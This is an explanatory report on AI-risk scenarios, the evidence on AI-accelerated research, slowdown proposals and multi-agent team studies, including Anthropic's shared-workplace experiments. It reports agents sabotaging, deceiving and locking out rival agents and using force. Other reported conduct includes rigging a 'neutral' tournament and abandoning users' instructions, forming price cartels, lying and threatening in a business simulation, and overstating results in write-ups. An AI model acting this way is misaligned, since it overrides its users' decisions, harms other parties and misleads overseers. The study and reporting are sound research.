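Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the production web requires agents that fail their own principals. A fully automated firm that was loyal to its shareholders would also join the web and produce as efficiently as any other, but it would use the proceeds as its shareholders wished. Christiano asked why a loyal automated chief executive wouldn't tell the board where things were heading, and why it wouldn't work as hard to secure food and oxygen as to build factories. Competition forces a firm to invest and grow, but it doesn't determine what the owners finally do with the wealth. In Christiano's view, the story is dangerous only to the extent that its systems are misaligned, which is the ordinary problem of getting one AI to do what one person wants.

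Critch replied that loyalty is a matter of degree and that competition reduces it. The automated chief executive at first checks in regularly with its board. The board then finds that these meetings make the company slower than its rivals, and tells the system to act without them. The system may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wants the others to stop, but they fail to agree on it, and Critch notes that antitrust law may hinder an agreement. Very small departures can also add up. If a system is 99.99% faithful at each of a million steps and the shortfalls multiply, it keeps 0.9999^1,000,000 of its original faithfulness, which is practically nothing.

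This arithmetic works only if errors accumulate and nobody corrects them. Christiano also rejected the example of the board, replying that a system which keeps its owners content while drifting from what they want is a textbook case of misalignment. The disagreement is partly about words and partly about the practical question of how much work it takes to check a system's aims. If a small team can do it in a couple of days, the system starts out nearly loyal and the danger comes from firms that skip the check to save time, but if the check takes as much effort as training the system did, the danger comes from the system itself.

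Another participant in the debate doubted that governments would stand by, arguing that the United States and China are rich, few in number and able to coerce companies, and that loyal AI advisers would warn their leaders that they were about to die. Critch was less confident, and put the chance that two or more cultures would race each other into extinction this century at 10% or more, compared with about 3% for a takeover by a single system.

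Christiano's objection is strong against the extinction at the end of the story, since it's hard to see why loyal machines would let their owners suffocate. It gives much less reason to think that people who own nothing would be safe, because a firm can serve its shareholders perfectly while everybody else loses both their wages and their bargaining power. Gradual disempowerment could therefore become severe even if every agent did as it was told.

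### What the evidence supports

The one-company scenario depends on these steps:

- Agents take over most of the work of AI research.
- Their work makes research much faster.
- The faster research produces better agents, and the cycle continues without running short of computing power or good ideas.
- The copies act as a unit, with aims that their developer did not choose.
- The developer misses the warning signs, or sees them and carries on.

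Agents have begun taking over AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. However, people supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence that agents make research faster. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. Their main measurement used an index that combines scores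 from many benchmarks, and it showed improvement at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR says the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Outsiders can do little to settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

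Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra judged that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already reached the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the acceleration threshold, based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

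It is much less clear whether the acceleration will cause further acceleration. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this to mean that full recursive self-improvement (AI that repeatedly builds better AI) may be less than a year away. But a bottleneck might not be visible until a company reaches it. The discussion of Kwa's post on how much Anthropic's researchers gain from AI explains how. If coding takes up half of a project's time and agents make it instantaneous, the other half still takes as long as before, so the project can go at most twice as fast. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree about how well such a model fits real research.

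Coming up with good ideas is an obvious candidate for the slow half. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method, so they weren't really inventing it.

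Epoch AI's and METR's results are compatible. Agents can double a company's speed by writing code and running experiments while people supply the ideas, and in *AI 2027* the models become good at coding before they become good at choosing experiments. But for research to run without people, as it eventually does at OpenBrain, agents have to pass a test like Epoch AI's. Epoch AI tested only two unaided models on a single task, which is weak evidence that agents are far from passing.

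*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the *AI 2027* team, predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI, even if it had the best human researchers in the world. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. It calculates from METR's report that AI is already making progress 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up that comes five months earlier than in *AI 2027*.

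The forecast uses several methods. If the models' skill at choosing research directions keeps improving at its recent rate, a superhuman researcher would arrive between July and September 2027. Extending the speed-ups that researchers themselves report gives mid-2028. The group's computer model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the simulated futures that match the 1.7 figure. These methods are less independent than they look because they draw heavily on what has happened at one company over about a year.

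The group's dates have also shifted considerably. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the pace in the story, a figure later revised to 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed little. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model then gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high, and the group attributes the mismatch mostly to the model. They may well be right, but their forecast has shifted this much in three months before and could shift back.

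METR and Epoch AI measured how well models do research, which is not direct evidence about whether the copies would act as a unit with their own aims. A company could automate all of its research and still have a large set of tools that stop when somebody switches them off.

The production web has less evidence behind it, partly because it is a claim about the whole economy. For it to happen, competition must push firms to hand over decisions as well as tasks, and the automated firms must then trade mainly with one another. After that, owners and governments must lose the ability to redirect them, and everyone must fail to agree on slowing down. Agents from different companies already deal with each other in supply chains and finance, but the firms they work for ultimately sell to people. A useful warning sign would be a rise in the share of automated firms' sales that goes to other automated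 firms and never leads to anything a person buys.

### Proposals to slow the process down

There is better evidence about the failure to agree, because people who build AI have complained of it. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development. Each of their companies could already slow down on its own, but the employees' appeal to government suggests that, like Critch's boards, they don't expect any company to do so.

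Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block dangerous training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

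The waiting period is aimed at the cycle in *AI 2027*, where each model helps to build its successor before anybody has understood it. It would give testers time to find the kind of warning that OpenBrain gets about Agent-4. But a wait delays more progress as research speeds up. At twice the old pace, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay progress that used to take four to six months. At OpenBrain's pace in September 2027, it would delay progress in algorithms that used to take 8 to 12 years. OpenBrain leads its Chinese rival by only two months, so the wait would use up its whole lead unless the rival waited too.

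David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The charge is partly plausible, because big companies can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a newcomer can, and a slowdown that binds everyone protects whoever is ahead. The charge fits the waiting period less well, because the wait would most restrict the leaders, which already have a much stronger model to use. Lawmakers could also exempt smaller developers, though one that was catching up fast could then skip the wait.

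Lifland and colleagues want more than a wait, and call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Christiano, who had defended loyal agents against Critch, now thinks that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). This is consistent with his earlier argument, which was about what loyal agents would do, not whether companies know how to build them. Anthropic has delayed training its next model and adopted a 14-day wait of its own, according to an Ars Technica report summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants to make compulsory, as might be expected when Anthropic's rivals have promised nothing.

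A waiting period would do little about the production web, which could grow out of existing models and has no single training run for a government to delay. Critch proposes making competition less intense and helping firms and countries reach agreements they can trust. Rules for the markets in which agents trade, such as those Google DeepMind's researchers have proposed, are closer to this approach than a waiting period is. However, competing firms that agreed to automate more slowly might be breaking antitrust law.

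## Agent teams built by developers, and when more agents help

Scenarios in which very large groups of agents take over research or an economy assume that a group can do more than its members could separately. Developers can test this on a small scale by giving the same task to one agent and to a team. In Google's tests, the best kind of team scored 81% higher than a single agent at financial analysis, while the worst scored 70% lower at a planning game.

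### Google's scaling study

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers at the end. A centralised team has an orchestrator that directs the agents and combines their results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another until they agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its members can also contact each other.

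The researchers tested all five arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four sets of tasks, for a total of 180 configurations. A later revision added two more sets of tasks, bringing the total to 260. Every configuration had the same tools, instructions and computing budget, so the agents in a team had to share the budget that a single agent had to itself. The study therefore measures the value of organising agents as a team rather than the value of extra computing power.

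| Arrangement | Finance tasks completed | Minecraft planning tasks completed | Average over all six sets | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 35% | 57% | 47% | 7 |
| Independent | 55% | 17% | 37% | 11 |
| Centralised | 63% | 28% | 46% | 28 |
| Decentralised | 61% | 33% | 48% | 26 |
| Hybrid | 60% | 35% | 45% | 44 |

The finance tasks resemble a junior analyst's work and are as easy to divide as the financial report in Tomašev and colleagues' example. Team members could research different parts at the same time, whereas a single agent had to research them in sequence and its research was too narrow.

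The planning tasks involve crafting objects in the video game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks of diorite on the crafting grid and made the wall. In the centralised team, one agent researched the recipe, a second checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third did the crafting. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages used up budget the team needed for thinking. Kim and colleagues rate the finance and planning tasks as almost equally complex, so the difference in results probably depends on whether the work can be divided rather than on how hard it is.

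Averaged over all six sets of tasks and all four kinds of team, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. They rarely helped when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because they had less room to improve and just as much coordination overhead. On a set of real software repairs, for example, single agents succeeded 52% of the time and every kind of team did worse. The threshold is only a rough guide. Decentralised teams did 6% better than single agents on office tasks that single agents completed 63% of the time, and centralised teams did 19% worse on command-line tasks that single agents completed only 34% of the time.

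Kim and Liu (2026) argue in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a January summary of the study, that smarter models increase the need for teams. The 45% threshold suggests the opposite, at least for existing tasks, because better models will pass it on more and more of them. Teams would then be useful mainly for the harder tasks that people set next.

### How errors grow

A mistake can do more damage in a team because other agents may build on it. Kim and colleagues calculated that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. An orchestrator can compare the agents' findings before combining them, but in an independent team no agent checks the findings.

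Kim and colleagues estimated these numbers from the text that the agents produced while working, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures caused. Independent teams failed 63% of their tasks and single agents failed 53%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often, not 17 times. The teams might have done better if the program that joined their answers had compared them or taken a vote.

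Teams also make different mistakes from single agents. Single agents had a 16–25% rate of overlooking something they had already established, and an orchestrator cut this to 8%. But teams can also misread messages or hand out conflicting assignments. These failures occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules.

### Predicting which team will work

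Kim and colleagues built a statistical model to predict the best arrangement of agents from factors such as the number of tools a task requires and how well a single agent does at it. The model was right for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a simpler model that used only the agents' capability.

Kim and Liu describe this as success on "unseen tasks", but the configurations came from the same sets of tasks as the rest of the data, so the figure doesn't show that the model would work for an entirely new kind of job. The model is much worse at predicting actual scores, explaining 51% of the variation in January and only 37% after the revision. A company could probably get much of the benefit by trying a single agent first and checking whether parts of the job can proceed separately.

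### The limit on speed

A team can save time even if its answers are no better. The limit comes from Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering that Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, applied to agents. If *n* agents can share a fraction *p* of a job, and the rest has to happen in sequence, the greatest possible speed-up is:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

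Suppose a job would take one agent 100 hours and 95% of it can be done in parallel. Ten agents finish that part in 9.5 hours, but the other 5 hours of work can't be divided, so the whole job takes 14.5 hours, which is 6.9 times as fast. With 10,000 agents, the parallel part takes about 34 seconds, but the job still takes just over 5 hours, which is about 20 times as fast. Going from 1,000 agents to 10,000 saves only about five minutes.

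These figures leave out coordination overhead. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adds a term for it to the formula, on the grounds that agents coordinate in ordinary language, which is less precise than the signals between processors. Agents that edit the same files can also undo each other's work.

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested the law by giving each team of up to five agents 20 programming tasks. When 18 of the tasks were independent, the teams typically worked 2.2 times as fast as one agent, which was significantly below the limit. Teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, did not fall significantly short of it. When 16 of the tasks depended on one another, extra agents saved almost no time.

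### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Amdahl's law applies to finishing a fixed amount of work, where 10,000 agents can be barely faster than 1,000. Adding agents can help more in a search where only one of them has to succeed. If each agent has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* agents succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in a thousand, 10 agents have a 1% chance, 1,000 agents have a 63% chance and 10,000 agents are almost certain to succeed. Copies of one model tend to fail in the same ways, so the real gain is smaller. There must also be a way to recognise a success, such as having a computer check a mathematical proof.

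In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the famous Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that it can when a smooth external force acts on the fluid.

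OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company organised the work. Staff started on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. They split the agents into groups whose members could message one another, and asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about fluids without viscosity (internal friction). Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution to build on.

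Staff also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Quanta Magazine, this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

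The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text) while working on Navier–Stokes. That is about 48,000 tokens per message, so they probably spent most of their effort working alone. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, but OpenAI used an internal model whose running cost is unknown.

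OpenAI does not explain how the agents in the successful group divided the work, or how many contributed to the proof. It also does not report a run with fewer agents for comparison. The model was new and still in training, and staff switched to an improved version partway through. The model, or the people who chose the problem and merged the ideas, may therefore have mattered more to the proof than the number of agents.

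### Agent teams as a product

Smaller teams are now an ordinary commercial product. *Google Antigravity Built an OS* (Google, May 2026) describes how 93 subagents built a simple operating system that could run Doom. They used Antigravity, Google's software for working with coding agents, and the cheap model Gemini 3.5 Flash. The work would have cost $916.92 at public prices. Google emphasises that the agents needed only a single prompt from the user, but they also had many thousands of lines of standing instructions.

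Those instructions gave each subagent a fixed role. An orchestrator divided up the project, workers wrote the code, and reviewers and critics looked for faults. After starting a certain number of subagents, the orchestrator saved its notes to files and handed over to a new orchestrator before it could run out of context. An auditor checked for cheating. In an earlier attempt, the agents had finished suspiciously fast, and Google discovered that they had been consulting records of past runs. The finished system lacked many features of a modern one, and computer science students often build similar systems.

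Google offered this arrangement as a preview to subscribers paying $200 a month. In November it previewed another command, /swarm, when it released Gemini 4 Carbon to paying customers, according to TecStudio's *Google libera Gemini 4 Carbon ao público e apresenta recurso de enxame* (2026). A customer types the command to start a team of named agents, which Google's documentation, *Swarm (/swarm)*, describes as splitting a task, working in parallel and coordinating on a shared message board while a verifier checks their work.

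Epoch AI reports that the multi-agent version of Anthropic's Research feature beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test, but used 3.75 times as many tokens. The comparison doesn't show that teamwork itself helped, because the gain may have come from the extra computing power. Customers may be happy with the team either way if the answer is valuable enough.

### Teaching agents to organise themselves

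Google's engineers wrote the roles for their operating-system team by hand. In August 2025, Epoch AI predicted that such fixed roles would fade away as developers trained models to divide up work themselves. Researchers have begun to work on this kind of training.

In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had a team of three agents develop its own working methods without retraining the models. The researchers used the older models o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3 because many of the tests are too easy for newer ones. The team practised on 15 competition mathematics problems. After each round, o3-mini read the record of the discussion and proposed changes to which agents took part, when and in what role. The researchers kept up to ten strategies that also worked on other practice problems, and used them unchanged from then on.

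On five sets of mathematics and physics problems, the team got 66.7% right, compared with 48.8% for its best member alone. Part of this gain came from extra computation, since o3-mini scored 58.7% when it played every role itself on roughly the same budget. A perfect judge choosing among the three members' separate answers would have scored 59.0%, which is also below the team's score. This suggests that discussion produced answers no member had found alone, although the team also had more attempts at each problem. In one case, all three agents began with wrong answers, but o3-mini then supplied the right method with a counting error, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the count and Claude checked the correction.

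Three copies of o3-mini using the same strategies scored only 56.0%, so the mixture of models helped. This somewhat supports the idea behind patchwork AGI that different models can make up for one another's weaknesses. But in Kim and colleagues' web-browsing tests, centralised teams of mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model.

Pappu and colleagues' second team, which worked on knowledge and logic, scored 72.8%, barely more than the 72.1% scored by one model playing every role. The team produced at least one correct answer to 87.9% of the problems but often failed to select it. Across eight sets of problems, teams tended to gain most where outside judges could tell correct reasoning from incorrect.

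Other researchers train the models themselves. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained four copies of a small model together, without a leader or assigned roles. The copies decided when to send and read messages, and all received the same reward if any one found the answer. Ngo had worried that a group score doesn't show which agent deserves the credit. Jha and colleagues didn't need to work this out, because they gave eight separate teams the same problem and reinforced whatever the more successful teams did.

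In one of their tests, each agent held a private number and the team had to produce the full list in order. Teams of eight, twice the size used in training, solved over 25 times as many of these problems as the best alternative method. In another test, agents explored copies of the same maze. Sharing discoveries cut repeated work by nearly half and raised the success rate by up to 9.4 percentage points over agents working independently with the same budget. Cooperation broke down when the researchers rewarded each agent only for its own success. These are toy problems, and larger models might be able to do the number-sharing task without special training.

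Even so, current models are often poor at sharing information. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) split the key facts of legal, financial, medical and software problems among several agents. The teams' success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower than that of one model given all the facts. Training that rewarded only the final decision improved both the teams' decisions and their communication. *Avalon-M1* (2026) also describes training every agent on one collective reward, with roles and hierarchy learned during training, but Jha and colleagues point out that the system still has a built-in chief executive that hires specialists.

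### Whether ability grows with numbers

The evidence does not show that teams generally become more capable as agents are added. More agents help when the work divides into separate parts, or when one success is enough and somebody can recognise it. Kim and colleagues found no significant effect of team size by itself, though they tested at most nine agents. Teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. Bigger teams also use more of their budget on discussion. Kim and colleagues project that a task taking 69 turns with six agents would take 157 with ten. A developer who can pay for a full budget for every new agent might see better results.

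Extra agents can make a task harder. In Jha and colleagues' number task, one agent has to collect a number from every other agent, so every transfer must work, and small failure rates compound as they do over a long chain of hand-offs. If each transfer succeeds 99% of the time, a given agent collects every number 97% of the time in a team of four but only 37% of the time in a team of 100.

A better model can also make a large team unnecessary. A month after the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems in mathematics. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate that each result took between 1 and 20 million tokens, too few for a team of 10,000 agents. The Navier–Stokes effort used at least 6,500 times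 as many tokens. But the model produced results on fewer than a tenth of the 4,000 problems it tried, and large teams may still be worthwhile for some of the rest. OpenAI could test this by giving the unsolved problems to teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, and to a single agent with the same total budget.

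## Anthropic's experiments with agents that share a workplace

Developers usually give teams of agents an orchestrator or have staff steer the work. In August 2026, Anthropic published experiments in which instances of its Claude models shared a forum, a code repository or a server, mostly with nobody in charge. The agents did well when each could work alone, but they interfered with one another when their work overlapped and sabotaged one another when their instructions conflicted.

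### Looking for flaws and building a game

In the most successful experiment, the researchers gave 45 agents identical instructions, a shared forum and a virtual machine each. The agents had to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which reports were valid and new. For comparison, other agents searched independently, each in a part of the code the researchers had chosen.

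With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 per flaw, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw. These figures overstate the group's advantage, because the independent agents had to look in the core code and roughly half of the group's finds lay outside it. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable within the core code. A group of Claude Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws.

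The agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw without being told to. Anthropic expects this kind of coordination to outperform independent search in future. For now it calls the two methods complementary, because both found only 12 of the same flaws. But those 12 are more than half of the 21 flaws the independent agents found, so independent search added only nine to the group's 266. Anderson thinks a real attacker would gain more from a group than this test suggests, because many agents can do more before the defenders respond.

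The agents that hunted for flaws hardly depended on one another. If one missed a flaw, the others could carry on. The researchers also wanted to test agents that had to rely on each other's work, as programmers do when they build something together, so they asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to create a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. They used five models: Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. They told some groups only to form teams, gave others a list of the teams to form, and gave others a "CEO" agent that assigned the work. All the games were bad, and the instructions made little difference.

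The models differed in how their agents worked together. The researchers measured how many of the agents' proposed changes were accepted into the shared program, and how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents edited the same files, found that their changes conflicted, and abandoned them. A group of 80 Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and a group of 80 Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few were accepted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. A high acceptance rate can therefore mean either that agents coordinate well or that they barely work together.

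Researchers outside Anthropic have also found that models that are good at a task can still be poor at coordinating. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested teams of identical models in a simulated world. GPT-5.4 had the second-highest score for ordinary task skill, but its coordination score was 4–7%, and at the hardest level the much smaller Gemma 4 coordinated better. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 17.5% at that level.

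### How a harmless habit becomes a group failure

Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents started work on an early version of the game at the same time, 18 each created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though nobody had suggested a subject. When the researchers asked a group to build something impressive, over half the agents chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

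These coincidences are mostly a nuisance, but the same tendency did damage when agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Some invented figures show how this happens. Suppose that the system can handle 100 requests a second.

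1. One agent asks 30 times a second so that it never misses an opening. The system has plenty of room, and the agent's job runs promptly.
2. Two more agents do the same. The system now gets 90 requests a second and still copes.
3. A fourth agent brings the total to 120, and the system has to turn away one request in six.
4. With 20 agents there are 600 requests a second, and the system turns away five out of six. An agent whose requests keep failing has every reason to ask more often, which makes the congestion worse.

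The system could handle every request if each of the 20 agents sent one per second. But if only one agent cuts back, it just frees capacity for the others. A developer who tested one agent, or even three, would see no problem with more frequent requests.

Anthropic suggests giving agents a central forum where they can agree on rules for sharing. A forum might well have prevented the flood of requests, but agents can also use one against outsiders. In the pricing game, rival sellers with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Having another copy of the same model watch the group isn't enough either, because the copy may share the fault. Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family.

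### Whom to believe

Agents that can talk to one another also have to judge whether what they hear is reliable. In one test, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could have caught the liar by comparing them, but nobody warned it that a scout might be unreliable. However often the scout lied, Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

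Another test required agents to listen to a lone dissenter. Groups of four chose between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, and only individual members knew the decisive facts. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Across 400 discussions per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17–36% of the time. The other models did worse than chance because their agents settled on the option that the shared facts favoured.

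Anthropic argues that making agents generally more sceptical would help them deal with the liar but make them worse at dealing with the dissenter, and that people solve this problem partly through institutions such as courts and reputations. This is a good argument against general scepticism as a fix, but Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a model can apparently get better at judging when to trust.

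### Three agents with contradictory tasks

In one experiment, researchers gave three instances of the same model, each on its own machine, access to a fourth machine running a Python program. They told each agent to port the program to a different language: Rust, TypeScript or Go. None of the agents knew at first that the others existed. The researchers let each conflict run for up to four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times per model.

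All the models quickly treated the interference as deliberate. They undid one another's work and protected their own, then automated both, so the conflict continued without further decisions from them. Some agents disguised their programs or made malicious code look like a rival's, and some used their administrative powers to lock the others out. In its written reasoning, a Mythos Preview agent recognised that a lockout might harm "real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable.

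The researchers sorted the endings into four kinds: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or the conflict remained unsettled. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs.

A truce usually began when an agent recognised that the others were following conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. It would leave a message in the shared files, explain its task, apologise and remove its malicious code. The agents then agreed to stand down and asked for a human to intervene. But in some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force before reversing what it had done and making peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated, and can act forcefully sooner.

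In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to see which language performed best. The Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents abandoned their users' instructions. This ended the conflict, but the agents had decided a question that belonged to their users. No deal could have satisfied all three users, because the program could move to only one language. The agents would have served them better by noticing early that their instructions contradicted each other and reporting it.

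### How far the results carry over

The researchers chose the contradictory tasks and gave the agents full control of the shared machine. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that this makes the experiment a stress test, and that the 98% figure doesn't show how often such conflicts arise in practice. Many companies would also give their agents narrower permissions, or would notice well within four hours that the program kept changing.

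But something similar has happened by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes agents assigned to solve mathematics problems. Faulty software sometimes started several Mythos 5 agents in the same folder, where they had to share files and a limited number of requests. Many of them shut down one another's programs and tried to protect their own. Anthropic found only one case of this kind when it monitored most of its internal use, so it seems to be very rare.

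The accident shows that agents can fight even when their tasks aren't contradictory. It involved the same model that nearly always made peace in the experiment. One reason the agents fought may be that they attributed the shutdowns to a safety filter, and so didn't know there was anyone to negotiate with.

It isn't clear whether Mythos 5's truces came from greater general ability or from training aimed at cooperation. Training can change how a model treats other agents. Anderson reports that Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business contest. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8.

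Anthropic's experiments used only Claude models, often with identical instructions. The company expects agents outside these experiments to vary more, because they will have different histories and come from different developers. That should make them less likely to all rush for the same resource at once, though agents from different developers might still respond the same way to the same incentive.

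Small habits also matter in models outside the Claude family. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from three providers. Four agents each received a short arithmetic problem and access to a shared place to store notes, though the instructions described it as the agent's own. Two of the agents each held half of one problem. In one run, one agent could work out the number 34 and the other 39, and both had to report the product, 1,326.

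The instructions didn't mention other agents, but they included the sentence "check your workspace again before submitting", and agents running on GPT-6 Astra read one another's notes in all 50 runs. When the researchers removed that sentence, the agents read one another's notes in only one run out of 50. Another researcher independently built a second version of the experiment and got the same result. A sentence that only makes one agent more careful can therefore open a communication channel between several agents. Here the channel helped them answer correctly, but agents could use it equally well for something their developers didn't want.

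### Partners from other model families

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested whether copies of one model work together better than agents from different developers. They used nine simple games in which partners could not agree on a strategy beforehand.

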